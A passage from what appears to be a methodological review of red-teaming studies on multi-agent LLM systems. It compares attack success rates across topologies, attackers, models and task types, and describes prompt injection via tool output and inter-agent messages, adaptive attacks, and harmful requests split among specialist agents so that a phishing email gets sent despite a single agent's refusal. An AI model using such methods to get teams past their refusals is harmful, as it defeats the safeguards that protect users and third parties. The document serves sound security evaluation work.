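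They also conclude that vulnerability comes from the architecture, not the model, because success rates differed more between attacks than between models. But they tested only one architecture, so the differences between attacks could just as well come from the hostile text or the success checks. Showing that the architecture is responsible would require running the same attacks on another one. They put the largest gap between models at 7 points, although their own range for prompt injection spans 11.

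Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, used a more consistent success check. They attacked a team of six agents that analyses financial documents, and counted an attack as successful if the target did something outside its permitted role. Attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time through user input, 28 per cent through manipulation of the orchestrator's coordination, 31 per cent through messages between agents, and 43 per cent through tool output.

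The tool-output attacks might have succeeded more than twice as often as the user-input attacks simply because their texts were better. The four figures are averages over 14 attacks, each with its own 50 hostile texts, and Paul and Nandy rewrote texts that failed in early rounds to get past each text's target agent. Tool output may still be that much more dangerous than user input, since models have had a lot of training against hostile users, and a retrieved document gives an attacker plenty of room to hide an instruction.

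Their own results show how much the type of attack can matter. Eight of the 14 attacks target only the orchestrator, and their success rates range from 16 to 32 per cent. Some of this variation comes from the route, because some of these attacks arrive through user input and others through messages from other agents. But even among the three that arrive through user input, the rates range from 16 to 22 per cent.

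Paul and Nandy tested three older models but reported only the highest rate for each attack, so their figures are probably somewhat too high. For example, if all three models had a true rate of 30 per cent, the highest of three results from 50 attempts each would average about 35 or 36 per cent. The rates for two positions may also come from different models.

The same hostile text has not been sent through both routes, so it is unclear whether the route or the text explains the gap. The route would explain it if a text written for a document succeeded 43 per cent of the time there and 19 per cent of the time as user input, while the text would explain it if the rate were 43 per cent either way. Some attacks can't be tested like this because they work from only one position. Only a planner can write a false plan, for example, so a result for a hostile planner measures the combined effect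 of the attack and the position.

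## How much depends on the attacker's skill and access?

The same agents can look almost perfectly safe or clearly vulnerable, depending on the attacker. In one benchmark, attackers succeeded on the first attempt in 0.3 per cent of runs and within 15 attempts in 11.4 per cent. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the attacker was weak or had too few tries.

A weak attacker can also hide differences between team designs. Suppose the refund shop tries its four agents as a star and as a chain. A crude demand for money might succeed 1 per cent of the time against both, while a cleverer one succeeds 20 per cent of the time against the star and 50 per cent against the chain. A very strong attacker, succeeding 99 per cent of the time against both, would also hide the difference. If the tester wrote the cleverer demand to target the chain, the 30-point gap may be due more to the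 attack than to the team design.

### Fixed, adaptive and replayed attacks

A fixed attack uses text that the tester wrote in advance and does not change. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses the target's responses to improve the next attempt. In a replayed attack, the tester resends an attack that has already worked, either to the same target or to a different one.

The attacker's budget is usually a limit on attempts, messages or model calls. The attacker's knowledge includes what it knows at the start, such as the topology or the agents' instructions, and what it sees after each attempt. For example, a customer of the refund shop sees the shop's answer but not the policy agent's reasoning.

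Skill matters even when the attacker's position stays the same. In Ju and colleagues' consensus game, a trained insider cut agreement to 14 per cent, while a simple prompted insider left it at 32.4 per cent.

No tester can try every permitted attack, so apart from sampling and scoring errors, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. If attacks succeed 10 per cent of the time against the star layout and 30 per cent against the chain, the chain's worst case is at least 30 per cent, but an untried attack might still succeed against the star 60 per cent of the time.

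### Better attackers, same defenders

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders. In each of 21 scenarios, the defender does an ordinary job, such as reviewing code or drafting replies to support tickets, and the attacker controls part of what the defender reads. An automatic check tests for a forbidden output, such as a secret password. Each of the nine attacker-defender pairings had five battles per scenario, for a total of 945.

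A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and feedback from the success check, while the defender starts each round with no memory of the last. All the defenders are single agents without tools, so the study is more useful for deciding how to test a team than how to design one.

The table shows how often each defender failed within a given number of rounds.

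| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The rate was still rising when the battles ended, so 11.4 per cent is not an upper limit. Opus did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 at three, five and ten rounds and slightly better at 15, but these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

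Extra attempts alone don't explain the rise. In a control experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that couldn't see them won none of 36 with the same limit of 15 attempts. Opus got most of the benefit, winning 11 of its 18 battles with access to the history, while GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18.

In the main test, the choice of attacker mattered at least as much as the choice of defender.

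| Attacker | Success against Opus | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 3 |

When Gemini was the attacker, the Gemini defender failed more than three times as often as the GPT-5.4 defender. A tester who used only GPT-5.4 as the attacker would have missed this difference, because the two defenders failed equally often against it.

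The clearest case is a scenario in which the attacker tries to get a rejected conference paper accepted. Jain and colleagues repeated it with 20 battles for each pairing of attacker and defender. Against the Gemini defender, Opus won 11 battles and the Gemini attacker won 15. The other two defenders lost only one of their combined 120 battles. GPT-5.4, the weakest attacker, won no battles against any defender, so testing with it alone would not have revealed the large difference between defenders.

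However, how models rank as attackers depends on the scenario. GPT-5.4 won 8 of 15 battles in a scenario where the attacker poses as a game's administrator to get goods for free, while Opus won none of 15. This difference may not be stable, since in a later experiment Opus won 10 of 15 battles against Gemini in that scenario, after losing all five in the main test. GPT-5.4's low overall score may also partly reflect refusals to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues list as a limitation of using language models as attackers.

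Each pairing fought five battles per scenario, so most individual results are very uncertain. One win in five is compatible with a true win rate from 4 to 62 per cent. Attackers succeeded at least once in 15 of the 21 scenarios, but the other six are not necessarily safe. A broader success check found forbidden text in three of those six, though some of it repeated what the attacker had supplied.

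In a separate competition, all participants used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote the software that builds its prompts and keeps track of earlier rounds. Average success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points between the attackers' programs and by 26.5 points between the defenders' programs. Naming only the attacker's model in a report therefore leaves out much of what determines the attacker's skill.

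Better knowledge of the target didn't always help the attacker. An Opus attacker's success rate fell from 57.4 to 31.5 per cent when the defender could remember earlier rounds. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker instructions suited to a defender with memory, and its success rate fell further, to 14.8 per cent, perhaps only because the new instructions were worse.

### What a replayed attack can show

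Jain and colleagues also took 62 successful attacks and replayed each one three times against each of the three models. The attacks succeeded in 67.2 per cent of trials on the model they had originally worked against, and in 11.8 per cent of trials on the other two. Neither figure is an ordinary attack success rate, because every attack had already succeeded once.

| Attack originally beat | Success against Opus | Success against GPT-5.4 | Success against Gemini |
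|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 44.4% | 13.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.8% | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.6% | 5.3% | 73.7% |

Opus had the lowest failure rate in the live battles, but it looks like the weakest model in the first row because those attacks came from battles against Opus. Averaging over the whole set biases the comparison against Gemini, since 38 of the 62 attacks came from battles against Gemini. Gemini failed in 60.8 per cent of all replays, but in 40.3 per cent of those using attacks first found against another model.

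The same problem can arise when a tester compares team designs. If the tester develops an attack against a star network and replays it against a mesh, a lower success rate on the mesh may only mean that the attacker would need to write a new message. Replay is better suited to checking whether a known attack still works after a fix.

### Topology rankings can change with the attack

*Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested teams with TOMA, an attack that takes the team's topology into account. The attacker controls only outside content, such as a web page, and tries to influence an agent that can run commands but has no contact with outsiders. The tests covered 180 configurations, combining three software frameworks, five topologies, three models, two ordinary tasks and two goals, with 50 runs of each configuration. Reported success rates ranged from 40 to 78 per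 cent.

Weaker attacks would have made the teams look much safer. Two existing attacks had success rates of 37 to 77 per cent against single agents and zero against all three team frameworks. That comparison exaggerates the protection from teamwork, because an attack on a single agent counted as successful if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a team had to make it carry out a harmful action such as deleting a file.

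The tests used the same frameworks, models, tasks and goals for every topology, but the attack varied because TOMA adapts its text and route to each team. This is a reasonable way to test what one attacker could do to each design, but it can't show whether a topology is weak in itself or whether this attacker plans particularly well for it.

A further test by Liang and colleagues suggests that route planning matters a great deal. They replaced TOMA's planner with a simpler one that always takes the shortest path. The table averages their results over frameworks, models and goals.

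| Topology | Full planner | Shortest path |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 64% | 46% |
| Tree | 61% | 61% |
| Ring | 57% | 57% |
| Chain | 54% | 54% |
| Mesh | 51% | 25–27% |

The mesh result is a range because some of the published figures are inconsistent. The star was the most vulnerable topology under the full planner but ranked fourth under the simpler one. The mesh was nearly as vulnerable as the chain under the full planner but about half as vulnerable as the chain under the simpler one. Liang and colleagues explain that the planner matters only where there are several useful routes to choose from.

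An attacker that ignored the topology did far worse. On the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 teams, its average success rate was between 10 and 15 per cent on every topology, a spread of about 5 points, compared with 12 points for the full attack. A tester who had only the weaker attack might have concluded that topology hardly matters.

The attacker in TOMA doesn't know the topology at first, but it can question the team and read the final answers. Its reconstructions averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and chains were the easiest to reconstruct. Another method, *WebWeaver* (2026), did worse on chains than on stars (0.28 against 0.51 on one dataset). So how well a topology stays hidden depends partly on the attacker's method. A tester can give every attacker the correct topology or the same chance to discover it, but results from the second choice combine how easy a team is to map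 with how easy it is to attack.

Liang and colleagues also report successful attacks in 17 of 20 scenarios (85 per cent) using two existing applications. They allowed up to ten rounds of revision per scenario, so this rate is not comparable with the 40 to 78 per cent for individual runs.

The most vulnerable topology also varied in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026), which studies attacks whose parts look harmless on their own. The paper compares a star, a chain and a branching network without loops. Before the researchers optimised the attack, the branching network was the most vulnerable with one model, the star and chain tied with another, and the chain and branching network tied with the third.

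Arif and colleagues write that optimisation narrowed the gap between topologies without removing it. Their figures support this only in relative terms and for two of the three models. For those two, success rates ranged from 10 to 40 per cent across topologies before optimisation and from 40 to 100 per cent afterwards. The highest rate fell from 4 times the lowest to 2.5 times, but the gap grew from 30 to 60 percentage points. For the third model, the gap grew on both measures.

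Some differences between designs are more stable. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026), attacks on six-agent teams succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the attacker was at the centre of a star network, 33 per cent in a fully connected network and 24 per cent at the edge of a star. The order was the same across six model families, which is good evidence that it doesn't depend on one model, but a different attack method could still change it.

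### Strong attackers and common attackers

A strong attacker gives a better estimate of the worst case, which matters most when a single successful attack would do serious damage. Testing with one also makes it less likely that a system looks secure only because the attacker didn't try hard enough. But an attacker with unlimited retries and full knowledge of the team may be much more capable than most people who attack a refund shop, many of whom may just paste in text they found online.

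One design can be safer against pasted attacks and another against adaptive ones, so the overall result depends on how common each kind is. Suppose pasted attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time against the star and 4 per cent against the chain, while adaptive attacks succeed 60 per cent of the time against the star and 30 per cent against the chain. If 5 per cent of attacks are adaptive, the overall success rate is about 4 per cent against the star and 5 per cent against the chain. If 20 per cent are adaptive, it is about 13 per cent against the star and 9 per cent against the chain. The chain is safer once more than about 9 per cent of attacks are adaptive.

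None of these studies measures how common skilled attackers are. Adaptive attacks probably don't require much human skill, since the attackers in *Adaptive Adversaries* were commercially available models and a battle took under seven minutes on average. Skilled attackers can make unskilled ones more dangerous by publishing what works. If the replay results carry over to teams, copied attacks would be a greater threat to a shop that uses a popular ready-made team, because someone may already have developed an attack against that design.

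## Do the same team designs rank alike on browser, desktop and coding tasks?

Team designs rank differently depending on the type of task. In the most controlled comparison so far, star-shaped teams completed nearly twice as many harmful browser tasks as chains, but fewer than half as many harmful coding tasks. On desktop tasks, the differences between designs were too small to rank them with any confidence.

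### The same 13 designs in three environments

For this comparison, in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag and colleagues gave harmful requests first to a single GPT-4o agent and then to teams of GPT-4o agents. The attacker was a malicious user who could only type requests. None of the agents' prompts contained safety instructions, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

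The tasks come from three benchmarks that other researchers had built for single agents.

| | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | BrowserART | RedCode-Gen | OS-Harm |
| Harmful tasks | 100, such as phishing, fraud and defamation | 160, with 20 for each of 8 kinds of malware | 44, such as harassment, fraud and forged identity documents |
| Ordinary tasks | 42 | 50 | 50 |
| Four specialists | Click, fill, scroll, navigate | Design, code, review, test | Click, type, press keys, scroll |
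| Overlap in tools | None | Three of the four can run Python | All can take screenshots and submit the result |

The first of the 13 designs is a single agent that has every tool. Three two-agent teams pair an orchestrator with an executor, and they differ in whether the executor gets a rough goal, a detailed plan or one step at a time. Three stars have an orchestrator and two, three or four specialists. A chain and a mesh each have four specialists and no orchestrator. The last four designs are versions of the four-specialist star or the mesh in which the agents see more of what has happened so far.

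Each run ends in one of four outcomes. The team may refuse during planning, refuse later when an agent receives its part of the work, do something harmful without finishing the task (partial harm), or finish the task (completed harm). Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of scoring by stage for claims about how attacks spread, because an overall attack success rate doesn't distinguish an attack that fails immediately from one that passes through several agents before one blocks it.

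### Star and chain change places

The table gives the results for GPT-4o. All the teams in it have four specialists with private memory.

| Environment and design | Refused at planning | Refused later | Partial harm | Completed harm | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, single agent | 75.0% | 1.0% | 14.0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |
| Browser, star | 45.0% | 2.0% | 22.0% | 31.0% | 97.6% |
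| Browser, chain | 53.0% | 6.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 95.2% |
| Browser, mesh | 78.0% | 4.0% | 11.0% | 7.0% | 81.0% |
| Coding, single agent | 84.4% | 2.5% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 58.0% |
| Coding, star | 25.6% | 31.9% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 48.0% |
| Coding, chain | 8.1% | 26.2% | 23.1% | 42.5% | 56.0% |
| Coding, mesh | 33.1% | 26.9% | 19.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| Desktop, single agent | 68.2% | 9.1% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
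| Desktop, star | 63.6% | 20.5% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| Desktop, chain | 65.9% | 11.4% | 6.8% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Desktop, mesh | 70.5% | 9.1% | 6.8% | 13.6% | 0.0% |

Hagag and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but a reader can work them out from the rates and the number of tasks. If two designs have rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ over *n* runs each, and the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is

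*p*₁ − *p*₂ ± 1.96 × √((*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*)

| Environment | Completed harm, star | Completed harm, chain | Star minus chain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31 of 100 | 16 of 100 | +15 points | 3 to 27 |
| Coding | 28 of 160 | 68 of 160 | −25 points | −35 to −15 |
| Desktop | 4 of 44 | 7 of 44 | −7 points | −21 to 7 |

The browser and coding intervals both exclude zero, but in opposite directions. The comparison shifts by 40 points from browser to coding tasks, with an interval of about 25 to 55, so the reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance.

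The data are enough to identify the worst design on browser and coding tasks, but not to rank all the designs from safest to most dangerous. On browser tasks, the star was clearly worse than the mesh and the single agent, but the mesh's 3-point advantage over the single agent could easily be luck. On coding tasks, the chain was clearly worse than every other design, while the star and the mesh were too close to separate.

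Treating the runs as independent is a simplification. Both designs attempted the same tasks, so comparing them task by task would probably narrow the intervals, but similarities between tasks would widen them. If results for the same kind of malware had a correlation of 0.1, the coding interval would widen to about −41 to −9, which still excludes zero. The study also reports no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much the results would change if the same teams tried the same tasks again.

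Errors by the judge models matter more for small differences. After fixing 15 scoring errors and making 20 corrections to the scorer, the researchers checked a tenth of the remaining logs and disagreed with 7 per cent of the scores. They corrected those too, but the logs they didn't check probably contain errors at a similar rate. Errors at that rate could easily create or hide a difference of a few points, but could hardly produce a 40-point shift unless the judges favoured the chain in one environment and the star in the other.

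### Why the desktop ranking is weak

On desktop tasks, the single agent completed two harmful tasks. The best team in the table completed only two more than that, and the worst team only five more. GPT-4o was also very bad at desktop work. Alone, it completed one of the 50 ordinary tasks, and none of the teams completed any. Hagag and colleagues explain that the model could complete some harmful desktop tasks because they are often simpler than the ordinary ones. A low number of harmful completions may therefore mean that the team tried and failed.

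The results for partial harm suggest that this happened often. If we count every run with at least one harmful action, the single agent and the chain each did harm in 10 of 44 runs, the mesh in 9 and the star in 7. By this measure, none of these teams was more dangerous than the single agent. The reversal between browser and coding tasks still appears under this measure, with a shift of 35 points instead of 40.

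Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini, also attempted the desktop tasks. Across all three models, the star completed 9 of 132 harmful tasks and the chain completed 19. The interval for this difference barely excludes zero, and it understates the uncertainty because each model attempted the same 44 tasks. The chain may well be more vulnerable than the star on desktop tasks, as it is on coding tasks, but confirming this would require many more tasks.

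### Delegation also has opposite effects

The next table shows completed harm for GPT-4o as the work is divided more finely. All the teams are stars.

| Design | Agents | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1 | 10.0% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| One executor, rough goal | 2 | 5.0% | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| One executor, detailed plan | 2 | 5.0% | 23.1% | 4.5% |
| One executor, one step at a time | 2 | 3.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% |
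| Two specialists | 3 | 38.0% | 25.6% | 4.5% |
| Three specialists | 4 | 27.0% | 23.8% | 6.8% |
| Four specialists | 5 | 31.0% | 17.5% | 9.1% |

Handing the work to one executor a step at a time lowered completed harm by 7 points in the browser and raised it by 16 points on coding tasks. The two effects differ by about 23 points (interval 12 to 33), which makes this a second well-supported reversal. Narrow tools can't be the cause, because the executor has all the single agent's tools.

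Specialists did much more harm than a single executor in the browser, but the harm didn't rise with the number of specialists. In both the browser and coding environments, two specialists did the most harm and four did less. Hagag and colleagues nevertheless describe the decline on coding tasks, from 25.6 to 17.5 per cent, as the opposite of the browser trend. The decline from two to four specialists could be due to chance in either environment, since the interval is about −1 to 17 points for coding and −6 to 20 for the browser.

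They also call the mesh the least harmful multi-agent design in the browser, but all three teams with one executor did better, at 3 to 5 per cent compared with the mesh's 7.

Performance on ordinary browser tasks did not predict the increase in vulnerability. The team with two specialists completed 40 of 42 ordinary tasks and the single agent completed 39, yet the team completed almost four times as many harmful tasks. The researchers say that specialist teams became both more capable and more vulnerable, but the gain in capability was only one or two browser tasks. On coding tasks, the specialist teams were less capable and more vulnerable than the single agent, completing 19 to 24 of the 50 ordinary tasks compared with its 29.

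### Shared memory has small and mixed effects

The researchers also let agents in the star and the mesh see either their own earlier reasoning or the team's full history.

| Environment and design | Private memory | Own reasoning | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, star | 31.0% | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Browser, mesh | 7.0% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
| Coding, star | 17.5% | 21.2% | 23.8% |
| Coding, mesh | 20.6% | 19.4% | 15.0% |
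| Desktop, star | 9.1% | 13.6% | 9.1% |
| Desktop, mesh | 13.6% | 15.9% | 18.2% |

All six changes from private to shared memory could be due to chance. Hagag and colleagues call the desktop results the clearest sign that memory makes teams less safe, but the steady rise for the mesh is only from six tasks to seven and then eight.

On coding tasks, shared memory raised completed harm by 6 points in the star and lowered it by 6 in the mesh, so the star had the lower rate with private memory and the mesh with shared memory. The difference between the two effects is borderline, with an interval from just below zero to 24 points, but it is still a good reason not to call the star the safest coding team.

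Shared memory had a larger effect on ordinary browser tasks, where the mesh completed 41 of 42, up from 34. Its rate of completed harm hardly changed, rising from 7 to 8 per cent. Inability to use a browser therefore doesn't fully explain the mesh's low rate of harm on browser tasks.

### Another study with changing ranks

Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) also found that rankings changed with the task in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*. They tested a single GPT-4o agent and five GPT-4o teams built with popular software frameworks. The table shows how often each completed a harmful task. It omits one team that has no web results. An orchestrator hands out the work in a centralised team, while agents in a decentralised team pass it to each other.

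| Design | Web tasks (SafeArena) | Running harmful code (RedCode) | Misusing tools (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.0% | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Magentic-One, centralised | 33.6% | 83.7% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, centralised | 16.8% | 52.8% | 19.0% |
| LangGraph, decentralised | 17.6% | 24.5% | 27.6% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 15.9% | 73.0% | 65.9% |

Swarm had the lowest rate on web tasks and the highest on tool misuse. Every team in the table did less harm than the single agent on web tasks, but Magentic-One was more dangerous than the single agent on code. In the other study, by contrast, most of the specialist teams did more harm than a single agent in the browser.

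This is good evidence that a ranking from one kind of task may not hold for another, but we can learn little from it about topology because the frameworks also differ in how they plan, what they put in each agent's prompt and how much freedom they give it. Magentic-One and LangGraph are both centralised, yet they differed by 31 points on code.

### Which explanations did anyone test?

Hagag and colleagues compared complete designs on the same tasks and inferred the reasons for the differences from the results. Even switching from star to chain changes more than the topology, because it removes the orchestrator and leaves four agents instead of five.

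The paper's main explanation is that specialists in a star see only their own instructions, while every agent in a mesh sees the overall goal. In one example, a single agent refused to write a phishing email, but the star sent it in four steps, with one specialist filling in the address, subject and text and another clicking "send".

This explains well why browser specialists refused in only 2 to 5 per cent of runs, but not why the orchestrator refused much less often when it had specialists. The orchestrator receives the whole request in every star, yet teams refused at the planning stage in 82 to 94 per cent of browser runs with one executor and only 40 to 45 per cent with specialists. Something about having specialists apparently made the orchestrator more likely to start, but the study doesn't isolate what.

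The shared-memory results also fit this explanation poorly. If browser specialists complied only because they lacked context, showing them the team's full history should have made them refuse more, but their refusal rate stayed at 2 per cent. The history may not have included the user's original words, so a better test would give every specialist in a star the original request and change nothing else.

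Arora and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Magentic-One did twice as much harm as centralised LangGraph on web tasks. Magentic-One gives its browser agent single actions, such as clicking a button, while LangGraph assigns larger parts of the task. But their stage-by-stage scores show that most of the difference arose earlier, during planning. LangGraph's planner stopped 52 per cent of runs, while Magentic-One's stopped 3 per cent. Among the runs that continued, the other agents in each team stopped about a third.

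The division of tools is another possible cause. In the browser, each of the four specialists has one kind of action that the others lack, whereas three of the four coding specialists can run Python. Hagag and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes coding teams safer as they add specialists. They didn't test this separately by removing the overlap while keeping four coding specialists.

A third explanation is that some steps look harmful even without the rest of the task. A request to write part of a piece of malware is more suspicious than a request to click a button. This fits the star's refusals after planning in 32 per cent of coding runs and 2 per cent of browser runs, but it fits badly with the 20 per cent in desktop runs. The researchers argue that splitting desktop work had little effect because individual clicks and keystrokes are hard to interpret, but that should make agents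 refuse less often. The desktop star's low rate of completed harm may owe more to GPT-4o's inability to use a desktop.

For the coding chain, they propose that design, code, review and test is such a normal sequence in software work that a harmful request starts to look like an ordinary specification. The chain refused only 8 per cent of requests at the planning stage, compared with 26 per cent for the star. However, this may explain only a small part of the 25-point difference in completed harm. If the extra runs that got past planning completed the harmful task as often as the others did, they would account for only 4 to 8 points. The rest would come from the stages after planning, where the chain completed 46 per cent of the tasks it had not refused and the star completed 24 per cent. Running the same four specialists in a less natural order would show whether the sequence matters.

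### The effect depends on the model

Five more models ran the browser tasks. The table shows completed harm, with GPT-4o for comparison.

| Model | Single agent | Star, two specialists | Star, four specialists | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 38% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
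| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 40% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 27% | 42% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3 per cent of harmful tasks in all 13 designs but 86 to 100 per cent of ordinary browser tasks, so it was refusing harmful work and not merely failing at it. For GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, splitting the work between two specialists raised the harmful completion rate by about 30 percentage points. Because changing the model can remove nearly all of the completed harm, Hagag and colleagues go too far when they write in the paper's conference abstract that architectural choices "govern" security and performance in these systems.

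The ranking of designs also depends on the model. Of the three four-specialist teams, the mesh was the least harmful with GPT-4o, but with Llama 70B it tied for worst, to within one task. The paper describes the browser ranking in one passage as broadly consistent across models, but the data better match its appendix, which says that topology effects follow no single pattern.

Only GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 ran the coding tasks, and GPT-5.4 had few failures, so the evidence for the reversal between browser and coding tasks comes almost entirely from GPT-4o, a model from 2024. GPT-5.4's results point in the same direction, with the star team completing three harmful browser tasks and no harmful coding tasks, and the chain team completing none and two. Five failures are far too few to confirm a reversal. The study also used fixed requests, and a more skilled attacker might expose differences between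 GPT-5.4 teams that these requests missed.

Hagag and colleagues attribute the differences between models to safety training, arguing that well-trained models recognise a harmful purpose from a fragment of the task. This is plausible, but they did not measure safety training separately, and the models also differ in age and ability. Llama 70B complicates the explanation because it did the most harm as a single agent, yet splitting the work between two specialists added only 15 points, about half the increase for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL. This may be partly because the split made it less competent, as its ordinary performance fell from 100 to 79 per cent.

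In these tests, all the agents in a team used the same model. Wang and Mannby (2026) combined different models within a team in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*. They found that weaker sub-agents made a strong orchestrator far more likely to accept a forged record, while sub-agents as strong as the orchestrator added almost no failures.

Counting only completed harmful tasks also misses one large effect of architecture on GPT-5.4. When an orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan, the team completed only 3 per cent of the harmful browser tasks but took at least one harmful action in 28 per cent of runs. The single agent did so in 3 per cent of runs. Specialists, which did worst with GPT-4o, took harmful actions in only 2 to 6 per cent of runs with GPT-5.4.

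## Why does a result from one kind of scenario fail to predict another?

A new scenario usually changes more than the task. The events counted as harm, the agents' tools and the wording an attack needs may also differ, and the starting rate of harm may be near zero. Even if each team's rate on each task stays the same, a different mix of tasks can change which team looks safer. Some findings do hold in new scenarios, though often in a weaker form.

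### Three strengths of transfer

Suppose attacks on the refund shop succeed 10 per cent of the time against a star team and 30 per cent against a chain. The owner now wants the team to handle warranty claims as well. The refund result could apply to warranty claims to three different degrees.

| Strength | What stays the same | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate | The attack success rate of each design | How much the shop is likely to lose |
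| Same ranking | The order of the designs from safest to most dangerous | Which design to choose |
| Same direction | Whether one particular change raises or lowers the rate | Whether that change is likely to help |

If all the rates carry over, so does the ranking, and if the ranking carries over, so does the direction of every comparison between two designs. The reverse is not true. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, the star, chain and mesh teams running on GPT-4o ranked differently on browser tasks than on coding and desktop tasks, but the mesh completed fewer harmful tasks than the chain on all three kinds of task. (On desktop tasks, the difference was a single task.)

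Weaker claims are also easier to confirm by luck. If the results in two settings were unrelated, the direction of one comparison would match half the time, and the order of three designs would match one time in six. One match in a new setting is therefore weak evidence that a direction holds generally.

### Different success events

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests attacks on teams of four agents in five domains: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. The benchmark, presented at the ACL conference in 2026, has 300 adversarial cases, ten for each of six attacks in each domain, and 100 harmless tasks.

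The six attacks have different criteria for success. A prompt injection succeeds if the team calls a harmful tool. A "Byzantine" agent, which gives false or useless answers, succeeds if the team produces misleading output or fails its task. Collusion between two agents succeeds only if both call their harmful tools.

The rule for what counts as collusion affects which team looks safer. In teams that ran on CrewAI, a software framework, both agents called their tools in 12 per cent of runs with an orchestrator and 8 per cent of runs in a fixed sequence. In the same runs, at least one agent did so 25 per cent of the time with an orchestrator and 30 per cent in sequence. The orchestrated team therefore looks worse if the rule requires both agents to call their tools, but better if one is enough. Both differences could be due to chance, but a tester who reported only one count would miss the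 reversal.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) reports tests on 485 scenarios from AgentLeak, which added agents that had no permission to see the private data and tracked where the data went. The share of scenarios with any unauthorised disclosure stayed between 60.6 and 62.8 per cent, whatever the team's topology. But with no attacker present, the data reached an added agent in 35 per cent of scenarios in a seven-agent star and 50 per cent in a seven-agent hierarchy. A tester who checked only whether any disclosure occurred would conclude that topology hardly matters.

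The ranking of software frameworks can also change with the type of disclosure counted. When Ogundoyin and Ikram counted all unauthorised disclosures, the leakage rate was 43.4 per cent for AutoGen and 23.7 per cent for LangGraph. When they counted only disclosures to added agents, AutoGen leaked less, at 20 to 38 per cent depending on the topology, compared with 35 to 50 per cent for LangGraph.

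Even studies that measure the same event may need different scoring rules. AgentLeak's judge scores each possible leak and counts those that score at least 0.72. On 299 cases with human labels, Ogundoyin and Ikram found that this cut-off would miss 19 per cent of real leaks with their own judge model, while 0.50 would miss 6 per cent. *ACIArena* includes a five-point scale for how fully a response satisfies an instruction. A success rate based on such a scale depends on whether a score of 3, given to a response with "noticeable gaps or errors", counts as a success.

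### Different tools and visible signs of harm

An agent can refuse a harmful action only if something it sees looks wrong, and scenarios differ greatly in how visible the harm is. In *TAMAS*, the harmful tools often have names that make their purpose clear. One deletes quiz records, and another promotes news articles that provoke outrage. In the refund shop, by contrast, the payment agent would use the same tool for a forbidden refund as for a valid one.

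This could make the benchmark overstate or understate the shop's vulnerability, and it is hard to say which. Agents should find an openly harmful tool easier to refuse. But for several of the attacks, Kavathekar and colleagues add the harmful tool to the team's toolkit, so the attacker always has a tool to use. In a real shop, an attacker might find that none of the agents can do what it wants.

A result for one type of data can also fail to predict the result for another. In the leakage study's hierarchical team, agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely forwarded structured identifiers such as account numbers and dates of birth to added agents (0 to 3.7 per cent). They forwarded confidential strategies in 27.6 per cent of cases, internal notes in 36.4 per cent and criminal histories in 63.6 per cent. Perhaps the model identifies an account number as private more easily than a sentence about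 someone's past. A test at a bank that tracked mostly account numbers could badly underestimate leaks at a law firm using the same team of agents.

### Floors and ceilings

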